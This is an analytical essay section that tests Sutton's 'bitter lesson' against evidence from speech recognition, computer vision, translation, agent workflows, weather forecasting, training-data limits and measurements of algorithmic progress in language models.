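The programme began in 1971 with a report that recommended drawing on six levels of knowledge, from acoustics to meaning. Within five years, a system had to understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. It could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech.

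Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University tried several approaches to speech recognition. In its Hearsay systems, separate modules for sounds, words and grammar generated possible interpretations and tested one another's. According to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, Dragon used hidden Markov models instead of the traditional rules. A hidden Markov model treats speech as sounds produced by a sequence of hidden states, such as parts of words. It assigns a probability to each step from one state to the next and to each sound a state can produce.

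A third system, Harpy, won in 1976. It stored every sentence it could accept in one large network of sounds. To recognise a sentence, it searched for the path through the network that best matched the recording, keeping only the most promising partial paths at each point, a method called beam search. Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, misinterpreted about 5% of sentences and used 28 million instructions per second of speech, less than a tenth of the allowance.

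*A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) groups Harpy with Dragon because both looked for a single best overall match, whereas Hearsay coordinated separate experts. That partly supports Sutton. But Harpy searched through knowledge that people had written by hand, including its grammar, its pronunciations and its rules for how sounds change where words meet. Only its sound templates came from recordings. It also won partly by saving computation.

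Statistical learning took over in the following decade. Many linguists objected that no natural language has the simple structure of a Markov model. Supporters of the model replied that it was an approximation, and that a designer can add hidden states for any part of the past that matters. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system of 1987 was trained on many people's voices, which allowed it to recognise speech from people who were not in its training data. Huang and colleagues consider the statistical framework, supported by computing power and large amounts of training data, the most important force behind the field's progress. They do not try to separate the effects of the three.

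The role of computing power was clearest in a commercial dictation program, Dragon NaturallySpeaking. Its developers spent 15 years trying to build the best recogniser that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. According to Huang and colleagues, they succeeded mainly by simplifying algorithms to get more accuracy from the same amount of computation, rather than by inventing algorithms with lower error rates.

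The next change was from one kind of learned system to another. For about thirty years, researchers had improved speech recognition by applying hand-designed transformations to the sound spectrum before passing it to the model, partly to imitate human hearing. Around 2011 deep neural networks replaced part of the older statistical model. Microsoft researchers used them to cut the share of wrong words on one test of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. Researchers then went back to simpler spectra, because the networks could learn more useful features themselves. This is the pattern Sutton describes, in which human knowledge helps for years and then becomes unnecessary, although the new systems at first kept the hidden Markov models.

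### Computer vision

In the ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. The winners in 2010 and 2011 got 28.2% and 25.8% of images wrong. They learned to classify images from features that people had designed, such as SIFT. In 2012 the best system of this kind got 26.2% wrong, while AlexNet, a neural network that learned its own features, got 15.3% wrong. By 2015 the best network had an error rate of 3.6%.

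AlexNet needed modern hardware but not a large budget. Its developers trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. They also depended on 1.2 million labelled photographs, which had existed for only a few years, and on newer training techniques. Computing power was therefore one of several conditions that were all met around 2010. There is no test of how far the older systems would have improved with as much computing power, although their lack of progress from 2011 to 2012 suggests that easy improvements were becoming harder to find.

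In 2020 Google researchers tested whether vision systems need even the built-in convolution that Sutton accepts. They compared convolutional networks with transformers, which learn which parts of an image to relate to one another. The large transformers did worse when trained on 1.3 million images but better when trained on 300 million. The best one then classified 88.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly and took about a quarter as much compute to train as a leading convolutional network, which scored 87.5%.

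In 2023 DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and matched the performance of transformers that had used similar amounts of compute. Built-in knowledge had seemed to help only while data were scarce, but at least in this case, the modest assumption built into convolutional networks did not hold them back at large scale.

### What twenty years of vision abstracts show

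*Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) looks for Sutton's pattern in papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The study sampled about 200 papers a year from 2005 to 2024. Three language models scored each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five measures, including preference for learning over engineering and use of methods that improve with more compute. These two scores rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020.

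The study also compared the total score with the number of citations each paper had received. The relationship was usually positive but weak. The score explained less than 5% of the variation in citations in most years and 17% at its peak, in 2015. For papers from 2017, one extra point out of 50 was associated with about 20% more citations. Papers that scored higher for search, the other half of Sutton's thesis, received fewer citations from 2016 to 2021 when the other scores were equal. But the five scores overlap so much that estimates of their separate effects are unreliable.

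The rise in the scores is good evidence that vision researchers changed how they describe their work, but much weaker evidence that the lesson is true, because an abstract can praise scalable learning without reporting a better system, and citations depend partly on fashion. No human experts checked the scores. The language models were probably trained on text about the success of deep learning, perhaps including Sutton's essay, so they may have recognised papers that took the successful approach. The 2024 figures are even weaker evidence, since the study counted citations that July, about a month after the conference.

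### Translation and specialised language models

Machine translation took decades to move from rules to statistics. In the early 1990s, IBM's Candide learned to translate French into English using the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Its main rival was Systran, which used dictionaries and grammar rules that people had built up since the 1960s. In a 1993 DARPA evaluation, judges found Candide's English more fluent but Systran's more faithful to the meaning.

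Google used Systran's rule-based software for many languages until about 2007, then switched to its own statistical system, which counted how often phrases corresponded in huge collections of translated text. In 2016 it moved to neural networks, and human raters found about 60% fewer errors on average across several language pairs. Training the network for one pair took about six days on 96 graphics processors, which would have been impossible in Candide's time, so cheaper computation was necessary for the result. But Google had already replaced rules with learning in the first switch, so the second only replaced one learning method with another that could use more compute.

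General language models have since overtaken some specialised ones. In 2023 the financial company Bloomberg trained a model with 50 billion parameters, using financial documents for about half its text. OpenAI's general model GPT-4 was trained with nearly a hundred times as much compute, by outside estimates. It answered 76% of one set of questions about financial reports correctly, compared with 43% for Bloomberg's model, which was still slightly better at picking out the names of people and companies. Neither model relied on hand-written rules, so the comparison is between scale and specialised training data.

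### Workflows around AI agents

The newest hand-built systems are the instructions and programs that developers put around a language model. An agent is a model that can take actions such as running commands or editing files, often over many steps. Its developers may require it to write a plan first, write tests before code, or have a second model review its work. These workflows contain human knowledge about how to do the job, and developers can test whether they still help each time a new model is released.

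In an early example from 2023, Microsoft researchers tested GPT-4 on medical exam questions using a procedure that looked up similar solved questions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and took a vote among several answers. This raised the model's score from about 82% to 90%. A year later, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 96% with a plain prompt, and adding worked examples tended to lower its score.

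Coding agents went through a similar change. In 2024 researchers at Princeton University designed special commands for viewing and editing files. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18% of the software problems in a test with these commands, and 11% with only an ordinary command line. In 2025 the same team released a program of about 100 lines that used only the command line and, with a newer model, fixed about 65% of the problems in a related test. The special commands were therefore no longer needed, but the scores don't show exactly how much they still helped, because the two tests contain different selections of problems.

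Zmiev (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, argues that each new model makes another popular workflow useless. He mentions several comparisons. The engineer Dan Luu tried 26 sets of testing instructions, along with some popular ready-made ones, on agents writing a data compression program. Agents without instructions did well above average, and those with the popular sets did worse. Kun Chen found that telling agents to write tests first lowered their performance. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, a minimal agent program from Princeton matched or beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's own agent software.

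These results are evidence that many workflows do not help current models, but they don't establish that the workflows once helped and that better models made them useless. Testing this requires running an old and a new model, each with and without the same workflow. If the workflow adds ten points to the old model and nothing to the new one, the new model has made it unnecessary, but if it adds nothing to either, it never helped. The medical comparison comes closest to this design, and it favours Zmiev's view. His timeline of which model made which workflow unnecessary rests mainly on his experience as a programmer, and he accepts that workflows still help smaller models.

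Developers improve models through better data and training methods as well as more compute, so newer models may have outperformed the workflows because of other human ideas used to build those models. A workflow that takes an afternoon to write can be worth having even if the next model replaces it in two months.

### The choice of examples

No one has counted how often learning methods win across a fair sample of problems. Sutton picked fields in which general methods had already won, and later studies have gaps in their data. Thompson and colleagues set out to study four oil companies but kept only BP, because two of the others had too little data and they did not trust the third's. For protein folding, predicting the shape of a protein from its sequence, they found usable compute figures in only five of about 200 papers.

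Exceptions are easy to find. Hand-written algorithms still do the core work in SAT solvers and route planning, where the problem is fully specified. Few people would count these as cases where learning lost, because nobody saw much reason to compare the two approaches. As a result, the published record looks more one-sided than it is.

Learning methods have also succeeded without much computing power. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes the Cranfield experiments, which tested document search in the 1960s. Automatic indexes based only on the words in each document, which used simple statistics as Graham's spam filter did, gave better results than indexes made by expert librarians. The researchers were dismayed by results that seemed to "offend against every canon" of their training. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which won the protein-folding competition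 of 2020 by a wide margin, took about eleven days to train on 128 TPU cores. It needed far less compute than the leading language models of the time, and its designers had built in a good deal of knowledge about proteins and geometry.

Weather forecasting is an exception, because a method built on human knowledge kept improving as computers got faster. Traditional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into boxes and use physicists' equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Smaller boxes give better forecasts, but halving their size in all three dimensions takes about eight times the computation. The US weather agency's error in predicting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a reduction of a third of a degree in this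 error, and that computing power accounted for 94% of the variation.

Learned weather models caught up with physics-based ones only in the 2020s. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. It learned from about four decades of past weather, which European forecasters had reconstructed by combining observations with a physics-based model. Each new forecast also started from an estimate of the current weather made with the same kind of model.

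## The need for data, and whether human text counts as built-in knowledge

GraphCast learned from about four decades of weather data, and faster computers could not have shortened the time needed to collect it. Premise 5 assumes that a lack of data will not hold learning methods back for long. Language models are the best test of this premise, because their developers already use a large share of the text that people have published.

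### Compute without data

In the Chinchilla formula, the error from limited text, B/D^b, depends only on the number of training tokens. A laboratory that has run out of text can still shrink the other error term, A/N^a, by building a larger model. For Chinchilla both terms are about 0.08, so an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would still have about half of Chinchilla's reducible loss. A laboratory with unlimited text could get the same improvement from about 50 times the compute, and could reduce the loss further with more.

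A larger model cannot save much text either. On the refitted values, the data term makes up 49% of the reducible loss when compute is split optimally between model size and data. If an infinitely large model removed the other 51%, the data term could grow 2.05-fold without raising the total, so the amount of text could fall by a factor of 2.05^(1/0.366), or about seven. Dwarkesh Patel makes the same calculation with the original constants in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) and gets a factor of about ten.

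### How researchers came to value data over algorithms

In 2001 hundreds of billions of words were available online, but most language researchers still compared their algorithms on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained several standard learning methods on up to a billion words. The task was to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Each method's accuracy, averaged over ten sets of such words, rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text and was still rising at a billion words. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided time and money between improving algorithms and collecting text.

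They acknowledged that they were lucky in their task, because the text itself contained the correct answers. The writer of a published article has already chosen between "principal" and "principle", so a program can hide the word and use it as the answer. Language models are trained the same way on every token. For most other tasks at the time, somebody had to label the examples.

More text also helped less with rare words. Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, measured the simplest possible statistic, how often each word occurs, in a billion words of text. Many of the estimates stabilised, but some never did. A word that occurs once in 100 million words appears only about ten times in a billion, so chance can easily make the estimate wrong by a third.

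The Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Their paper is the best-known defence of data over elegant theory. One of their examples was a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm worked poorly with thousands of pictures and quite well with millions.

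"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" also offered an explanation for why statistical methods succeeded first in speech recognition and translation, which are harder than many other language tasks. People already transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, and a system can learn from the results. There is no similar free supply of hand-encoded knowledge. One project spent $10,000 a page to encode a chemistry textbook, and at that price encoding a trillion web pages would cost ten quadrillion dollars.

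### When the text runs short

The free supply has a limit. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to start using all of it between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval). In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) put the growth of web text at 3% a year, while the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year.

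Text use does not have to grow as fast as compute, because under the best split between model size and data it grows only as about the square root of compute. If compute grows 4.3-fold a year, text use grows about 2.1-fold. If OpenAI had spent all of GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have trained on about 56 trillion tokens. From there, growth of 2.1-fold a year would exhaust the stock of 300 trillion tokens in early 2029. At 200 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio for Meta's Llama 3 70B, the model would have trained on about 180 trillion tokens, and the stock would last until the middle of 2027. A stock three times larger would last only a year and a half longer.

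In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It forecast a later date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than books and scientific papers, which made the usable stock about five times larger. Researchers also found that models could be trained on the same text several times without much harm.

### What repeated text is worth

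Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how far repetition can stretch a fixed stock. Suppose a model reads *U* different tokens several times, for a total of *D*, and reaches the loss that it would have reached in a single pass over *F* fresh tokens. The value of each repeated token is then

(F − U) / (D − U)

If a model reads a billion tokens five times, four billion of the tokens it reads are repeats. If it then does as well as it would have done on three billion fresh tokens, those repeats were worth two billion fresh tokens, or half a fresh token each.

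In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, tokens in the second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of the repeats then fell, reaching one half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, which is 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. With the text fixed, extra compute stopped helping at close to this point. For half a billion different tokens, the lowest predicted loss was at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and both a larger model and more passes made it worse. At that point, repetition has made the text worth about three times its actual size. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a similar allowance, so repetition does not move the dates above.

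Earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate repeated training text less well. Chai and Xiong found that the harm grows almost in proportion to the number of extra passes over the text divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. When they trained larger models on the same text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at two billion. When they increased the text along with the model, the best number hardly changed. Their largest models were thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones, so the exact numbers may not hold at that scale.

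### Unlimited compute and fixed text

A model that reads the same text too often starts to memorise it and predicts new text worse, which is called overfitting. Bryant and Liu account for this with a formula in which the loss rises with

h = k₁/N^p + k₂/T^q + k₃N^r/D^s

Here *D* is the number of different examples, *T* is the total number the model sees, including repeats, and the other letters are fitted constants. The three terms represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. Unlimited training removes the second term. The first then falls as the model grows while the third rises, so the best size is

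N = (p k₁D^s / r k₃)^(1/(p + r))

Beyond a certain network size, the lowest achievable loss rises even with infinite compute. In a test on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best network had about 250,000 parameters. The formula predicted held-out results better than its rivals in 16 of 18 comparisons.

Different training methods can change this picture considerably. Kim and colleagues restricted themselves to 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited compute. With the usual recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls each parameter slightly towards zero at every update and so discourages memorising. Larger models now kept improving, and with *N* in billions the losses followed

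L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Lovelace and colleagues similarly found, in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), that strong weight decay cut overfitting by about 70%.

So a larger model need not do worse, but there is a limit to how low its loss can go. Kim and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 3.47 for the model with 1.4 billion parameters and predicts that unlimited growth would lower it by only 0.04. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the limit to 3.27 for models with 300 million parameters, possibly because each model learns different patterns from the same text. The researchers estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match all these methods combined. They also trained a single small model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the benefit.

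If a factor of five holds at full scale, it would cover a little over two years of growth in text use. Compute can therefore replace some data, but each known method has a limit, and developing another requires a new idea.

### Turning compute into data

AlphaGo Zero avoided the limit by producing its own data. It played against itself, and the rules of Go determined who had won, so every game was labelled correctly without human effort. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code works similarly, since a program can check the answers. Patel describes it as a way of using compute to generate synthetic data.

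This only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If one attempt in a million is right, each useful example takes about a million attempts. Patel argues that this is why developers buy so many worked examples from human experts, such as lawyers who draft securities filings and consultants who write up market research. He says each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, and the companies that supply them earn billions of dollars a year.

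Generating training data also requires a reliable way to check it. A model that writes ordinary prose for its successor has no rules for checking which sentences are true, so it can pass on only what it has already learned, and some of that is lost. A phrase with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million phrases, and a successor trained only on that sample will not learn it. Over several generations the rare material disappears, a process known as model collapse.

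Developers can avoid collapse. A Next Web article (2026) on Sutton's criticism of synthetic data cites research in which collapse appeared when synthetic text replaced human text, but not when it was added to it. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic dataset of about 10 trillion tokens. But even when a mixture of human and synthetic text does no damage, a model may learn much less from it than from the same amount of new human text.

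Sutton calls the industry's turn to synthetic data "a big mistake". He told Sequoia Capital's podcast that nobody can synthesise data for other people's minds, and that any simulation of the physical world is tiny compared with the real thing. Somebody also has to decide which data to generate, so the data still depends on human judgement. These objections are strong for conversation and household robots, but much weaker for mathematics and code.

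### When concepts can replace data

People can also make up for scarce data by giving the learner information about how the things it is learning about are related. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (Davies and Sankar, 2026; first circulated in 2025) proves under what conditions this helps most.

In their main example, a farmer wants to know the effects θ₁ and θ₂ of two fertilisers on his crops. He can try any mixture of amounts w₁ and w₂ for which w₁² + w₂² = 1, and he observes

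y = θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + noise

A farmer who knows that two fertilisers work mainly by supplying nitrogen expects them to have similar effects. He tries them in equal amounts to measure their shared effect, and draws conclusions about both from one trial. A farmer without the concept of nitrogen treats the two effects as unrelated.

Davies and Sankar measure the value of trials by how much they reduce the farmer's uncertainty, as the average fall in the variance of the two effects. Suppose that each effect and the noise have a variance of 1, and that the effects have a correlation of 0.8. Perfect knowledge would then be worth 1, and the values are:

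| Trials | Without the concept | With the concept | Value of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.871 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.9804 | 0.9811 | 0.0007 |

The general version covers any finite number of unknown quantities. A concept is a direction in which the quantities tend to vary together (an eigenvector of their covariance matrix), and its eigenvalue measures how much of the uncertainty it explains. Davies and Sankar prove that conceptual knowledge is worth more when a few concepts explain most of the uncertainty, and that a learner who knows more concepts can do equally well with fewer observations. The value of the concepts may rise at first, but it falls to zero as the number of observations grows without limit. For example, with ten times as much noise, the nitrogen concept is worth more at two trials than at one, because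 a single trial provides so little information.

This gives a precise form to part of the bitter lesson, that built-in knowledge helps at first and matters less later. But here data makes the concept redundant. The model puts no limit on the farmer's computation, so more computing power would not change any number in the table. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of unknowns, whereas a language keeps producing new words and rare combinations, so a learner may never get close to the limit. A correct concept never does any harm in this model, so the model does not support Sutton's further claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds progress back.

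### Learning from scans and 3D data

Medical imaging has far less data than the web, because every scan requires a patient and a machine. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), from a laboratory at Brown University, notes that 150,000 CT scans are enough to train a general-purpose CT model. Developers train image generators on billions of pictures, but they train generators of 3D objects on fewer than a million examples.

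The comparison may make 3D data look more efficient than it is. The models do different jobs, and a CT scan contains far more data than a photograph. At 300 cross-sections each, 150,000 scans contain 45 million images. Some 3D systems also start from networks trained on ordinary pictures, as the essay acknowledges.

The essay was a reply to the researcher Vincent Sitzmann, who had called 3D a hand-crafted representation of the kind the bitter lesson warns against. The laboratory answered that instruments can measure depth and shape, which are physical quantities, so 3D data are as raw as photographs. That is fair for CT, although turning X-ray measurements into a 3D image requires a program with the physics built in. Here, human knowledge built into the instrument improves every scan, and nobody has to tell the model what a tumour looks like.

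### Labels as human knowledge

Brooks thought the success of learning had hidden the human work behind it. His example was a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this error because they know stop signs are red and can judge an object's real colour in different light, an ability called colour constancy. Tens of millions of training images had not taught the network this ability. He thought collecting better images and encoding the answer in their labels would build in knowledge just as much as programming a stage for colour constancy would.

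To program colour constancy, however, somebody has to understand how lighting changes the colours a camera records, while a person labelling photographs only has to recognise a stop sign. Labels therefore capture knowledge that people have but cannot put into rules, which is the kind of knowledge that stalled rule bases like Cyc.

Brooks's argument about cost is stronger. People wrote most web pages for reasons of their own, so developers got the knowledge in them almost free. Once developers have used it up, they have to pay for more human knowledge piece by piece, as they already do for examples written by experts. Learning from people then has the same problem as writing rules, because falling chip prices do not reduce what a lawyer charges.

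Brooks also objected that people can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from billions. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 100,000 to a million times as many. He considers several explanations for the gap. Evolution may have done much of the learning in advance, but the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is too small to store a large model's parameters. Counting what people see and feel raises the human total to billions of tokens, but blind and deaf people are just as intelligent without much of that input. The brain may correspond to a larger model, but according to the scaling formula, even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data.

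Part of the gap arises because people start a new task knowing more than a learning program does. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but only after 16 years of learning how objects and people move. In a 2018 experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, researchers disguised the ladders, spikes and other objects in a simple video game. Players took under two minutes to finish the normal version and more than 20 minutes to finish the disguised one, while the change hardly affected a learning program. Much of people's efficiency in new tasks therefore comes from what they already know, as with the farmer who knows about nitrogen. This does not explain how people acquire that knowledge from so little language.

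### Sutton's view of language models

In 2025 Sutton told Patel that it was an "interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. In the passage that ICLR Blogposts quotes, he granted that they scale with computation "up to the limits of the Internet", but said they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He wondered whether systems that get their data from experience would replace them.

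By 2026 Sutton was working on such a system at Oak Lab, a company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from what happens when they act. On the page for their conversation with Sequoia Capital, they explain the need for continual learning with the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that the agent's approximations need constant updating. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. The company aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts.

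He warned in his essay, though, against knowledge that researchers build into their programs, and nobody writes grammar or facts into a language model. Predicting the next token is a general method that also works on computer code and measurements of cells, and it keeps improving with compute as long as there is enough text. Language models therefore support the lesson under the essay's distinction between general methods and knowledge of the subject. The essay on ICLR Blogposts calls this reading a loophole because it ignores knowledge that people supply through the data.

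Other critics defend the use of human text as a way to save effort. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, agrees with Sutton that animals do not learn by imitating text, but argues that starting from nothing would mean rediscovering what evolution and culture have already found out. Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), sees imitation and reinforcement learning as continuous. He compares human text to fossil fuels because he considers it a necessary intermediate stage, but accepts that today's models do not learn while people use them.

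Both sides can cite Go as a precedent. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, which were useful, but AlphaGo Zero later beat it without them. However, Go has exact rules, and a program can practise it freely. ICLR Blogposts argues that human knowledge remains unavoidable where it is itself the subject, as in law or everyday conversation. An agent could learn French by talking to people, but they would still be supplying the data, and if a company trained its customer-service agent this way, customers would suffer from its mistakes.

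An experiment could settle much of the dispute. Developers would give two agents the same total compute, start one from a model trained on human text and the other from random parameters, and let both learn by acting in the same environment. They would then repeat the comparison with ten and a hundred times the compute. The task should have no automatic check and should not depend mainly on language, as with housework done by a robot. If Sutton is right, the text-trained agent's lead should shrink and eventually reverse, without people giving the other agent more help. If the lead stayed the same or grew, human text would be more than a temporary shortcut. If the lead shrank but did not reverse, the rate of shrinkage would give a first estimate of how much compute the other agent would need to catch up.

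## How much of the progress came from better algorithms

The other half of premise 5 is about algorithms. People designed the networks, training methods and chips behind every success of learning. If progress came mostly from their ideas, cheaper computation explains less of it.

In his reply to Sutton, Brooks argued that it was "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without human ingenuity when people had only moved that ingenuity elsewhere. A convolutional network recognises an object wherever it appears in a picture because people designed its front end to do so, and he thought that making the network learn this would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. Most learning problems also needed somebody to design a suitable network and training regime. Special-purpose chips depended on engineers to work out which shortcuts would save power without changing a network's results.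 Brooks wanted researchers to compare the total cost of each solution.

But most of the ingenuity Brooks lists is consistent with Sutton's advice to build in only general methods of discovery. A procedure for adjusting parameters is such a method, whereas Cyc's rule about half a table states something people had already discovered.

Convolution is a borderline case because Sutton accepts it but also lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. Convolution builds in the symmetry that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. One useful test may be how many subjects a design works for. Convolution works for sound and Go boards as well as photographs, so it contains much less knowledge of any one subject than a list of chess features does. Brooks's estimate of its value now looks too high, since Google's vision transformers did without it and needed about a quarter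 of the compute when given enough photographs.

Sutton could be right about which kind of ingenuity succeeds, and Brooks could be right that AI requires ingenuity, but neither measured how much ingenuity had contributed to AI's progress.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure an algorithm's contribution by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method reaches a certain loss with 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one reaches it with 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 3. At that loss, the new method helps as much as a computer three times as fast.

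The gain may be different at another scale. Suppose that the reducible loss of each method follows a power law in compute C:

old method: P × C^(−p)

new method: Q × C^(−q)

If a laboratory trains a model by the new method with compute C, setting the two losses equal gives the compute that the old method would need. Dividing that by C gives

gain = (P/Q)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

When the exponents p and q are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. When q is larger, the gain grows with compute, and the new method is a scale-dependent algorithm. For example, with p = 0.10 and q = 0.15, the last factor is C^0.5, so a gain of 3 at 10²⁰ FLOP becomes 30 at 10²² and 300 at 10²⁴ without any change to the algorithm.

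### An estimated gain of 22,000

Fields with standard test problems offer some early measurements. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019. In linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, algorithms became about 9 times faster over roughly twenty years, while hardware became 20 times faster. Algorithms for a harder version, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, became 50 times faster.

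For language models, Ho and colleagues inferred the gain from published results. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training text and the loss on a standard test. Then they fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which every parameter and every token counts for more each year:

L = A/(N × e^(gt))^a + B/(D × e^(ht))^b

Here *t* is the time in years, and *g* and *h* are the rates at which model size and text become more effective. They left out the irreducible loss E because they could not estimate it well from their data. Since compute is proportional to N × D, these gains multiply effective compute by e^(g + h) each year. In their preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

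Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this comes to a gain of about 22,000-fold, or roughly threefold a year. The compute that developers actually used grew about a millionfold, so together the two gains were equivalent to 22 billion times more compute. Algorithms accounted for about 42% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. A different calculation, based on estimates of how much each factor lowered the loss between pairs of models, attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scale and 5–40% to algorithms.

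The method counts any improvement over time that isn't explained by model size or the amount of text as algorithmic progress, even if it came from better text. Ho and colleagues warned that no pair of models in their data showed a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000. In their main fit, they also assumed that an innovation helps small and large models equally, which they thought was probably false.

The economist Parker Whitfill objected that the laboratories with better methods may also have used more compute, in which case algorithmic progress might have been up to nine times slower than the study estimated. Anson Ho, the study's first author, later discussed this objection in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

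### Testing the innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which algorithms could explain a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They ran ablation experiments on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an alternative and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

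| Newer choice | Older or alternative choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each main step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's updates | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a formula applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
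| Best schedule for shrinking the updates | Other common schedules | Under 1.05× |

The improvements also gave a smaller gain together than the product of their separate gains. For four improvements to the transformer, that product was 3.55, but the combined gain was only 1.33. For all the changes that separate the modern transformer from the LSTM (long short-term memory), the network that dominated language modelling before 2017, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing changes separately to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it, so the test would exaggerate the newer engine's contribution.

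They could not easily test some other innovations at this size, so they took rough factors from the literature: 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters on each token, 3 for better text, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of about 76, which is about 290 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows

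Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM processes one token at a time and has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. A transformer can access all the earlier tokens directly and learns which of them matter for the next prediction.

On the fitted curves, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The transformer's reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067). By the formula for the gain, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. Both exponents are smaller in magnitude than Chinchilla's, which came from different text, split into tokens differently, so the difference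 between the transformer's exponent and the LSTM's is more informative than either value.

Neither the four later improvements to the transformer nor the choice of AdamW changed its exponent much. The move from Kaplan's rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text to Chinchilla's was the only other change whose effect clearly depended on scale. The two rules perform almost equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but their performance diverges for larger models.

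To compare their results with the estimate of 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the typical compute of a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's split | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
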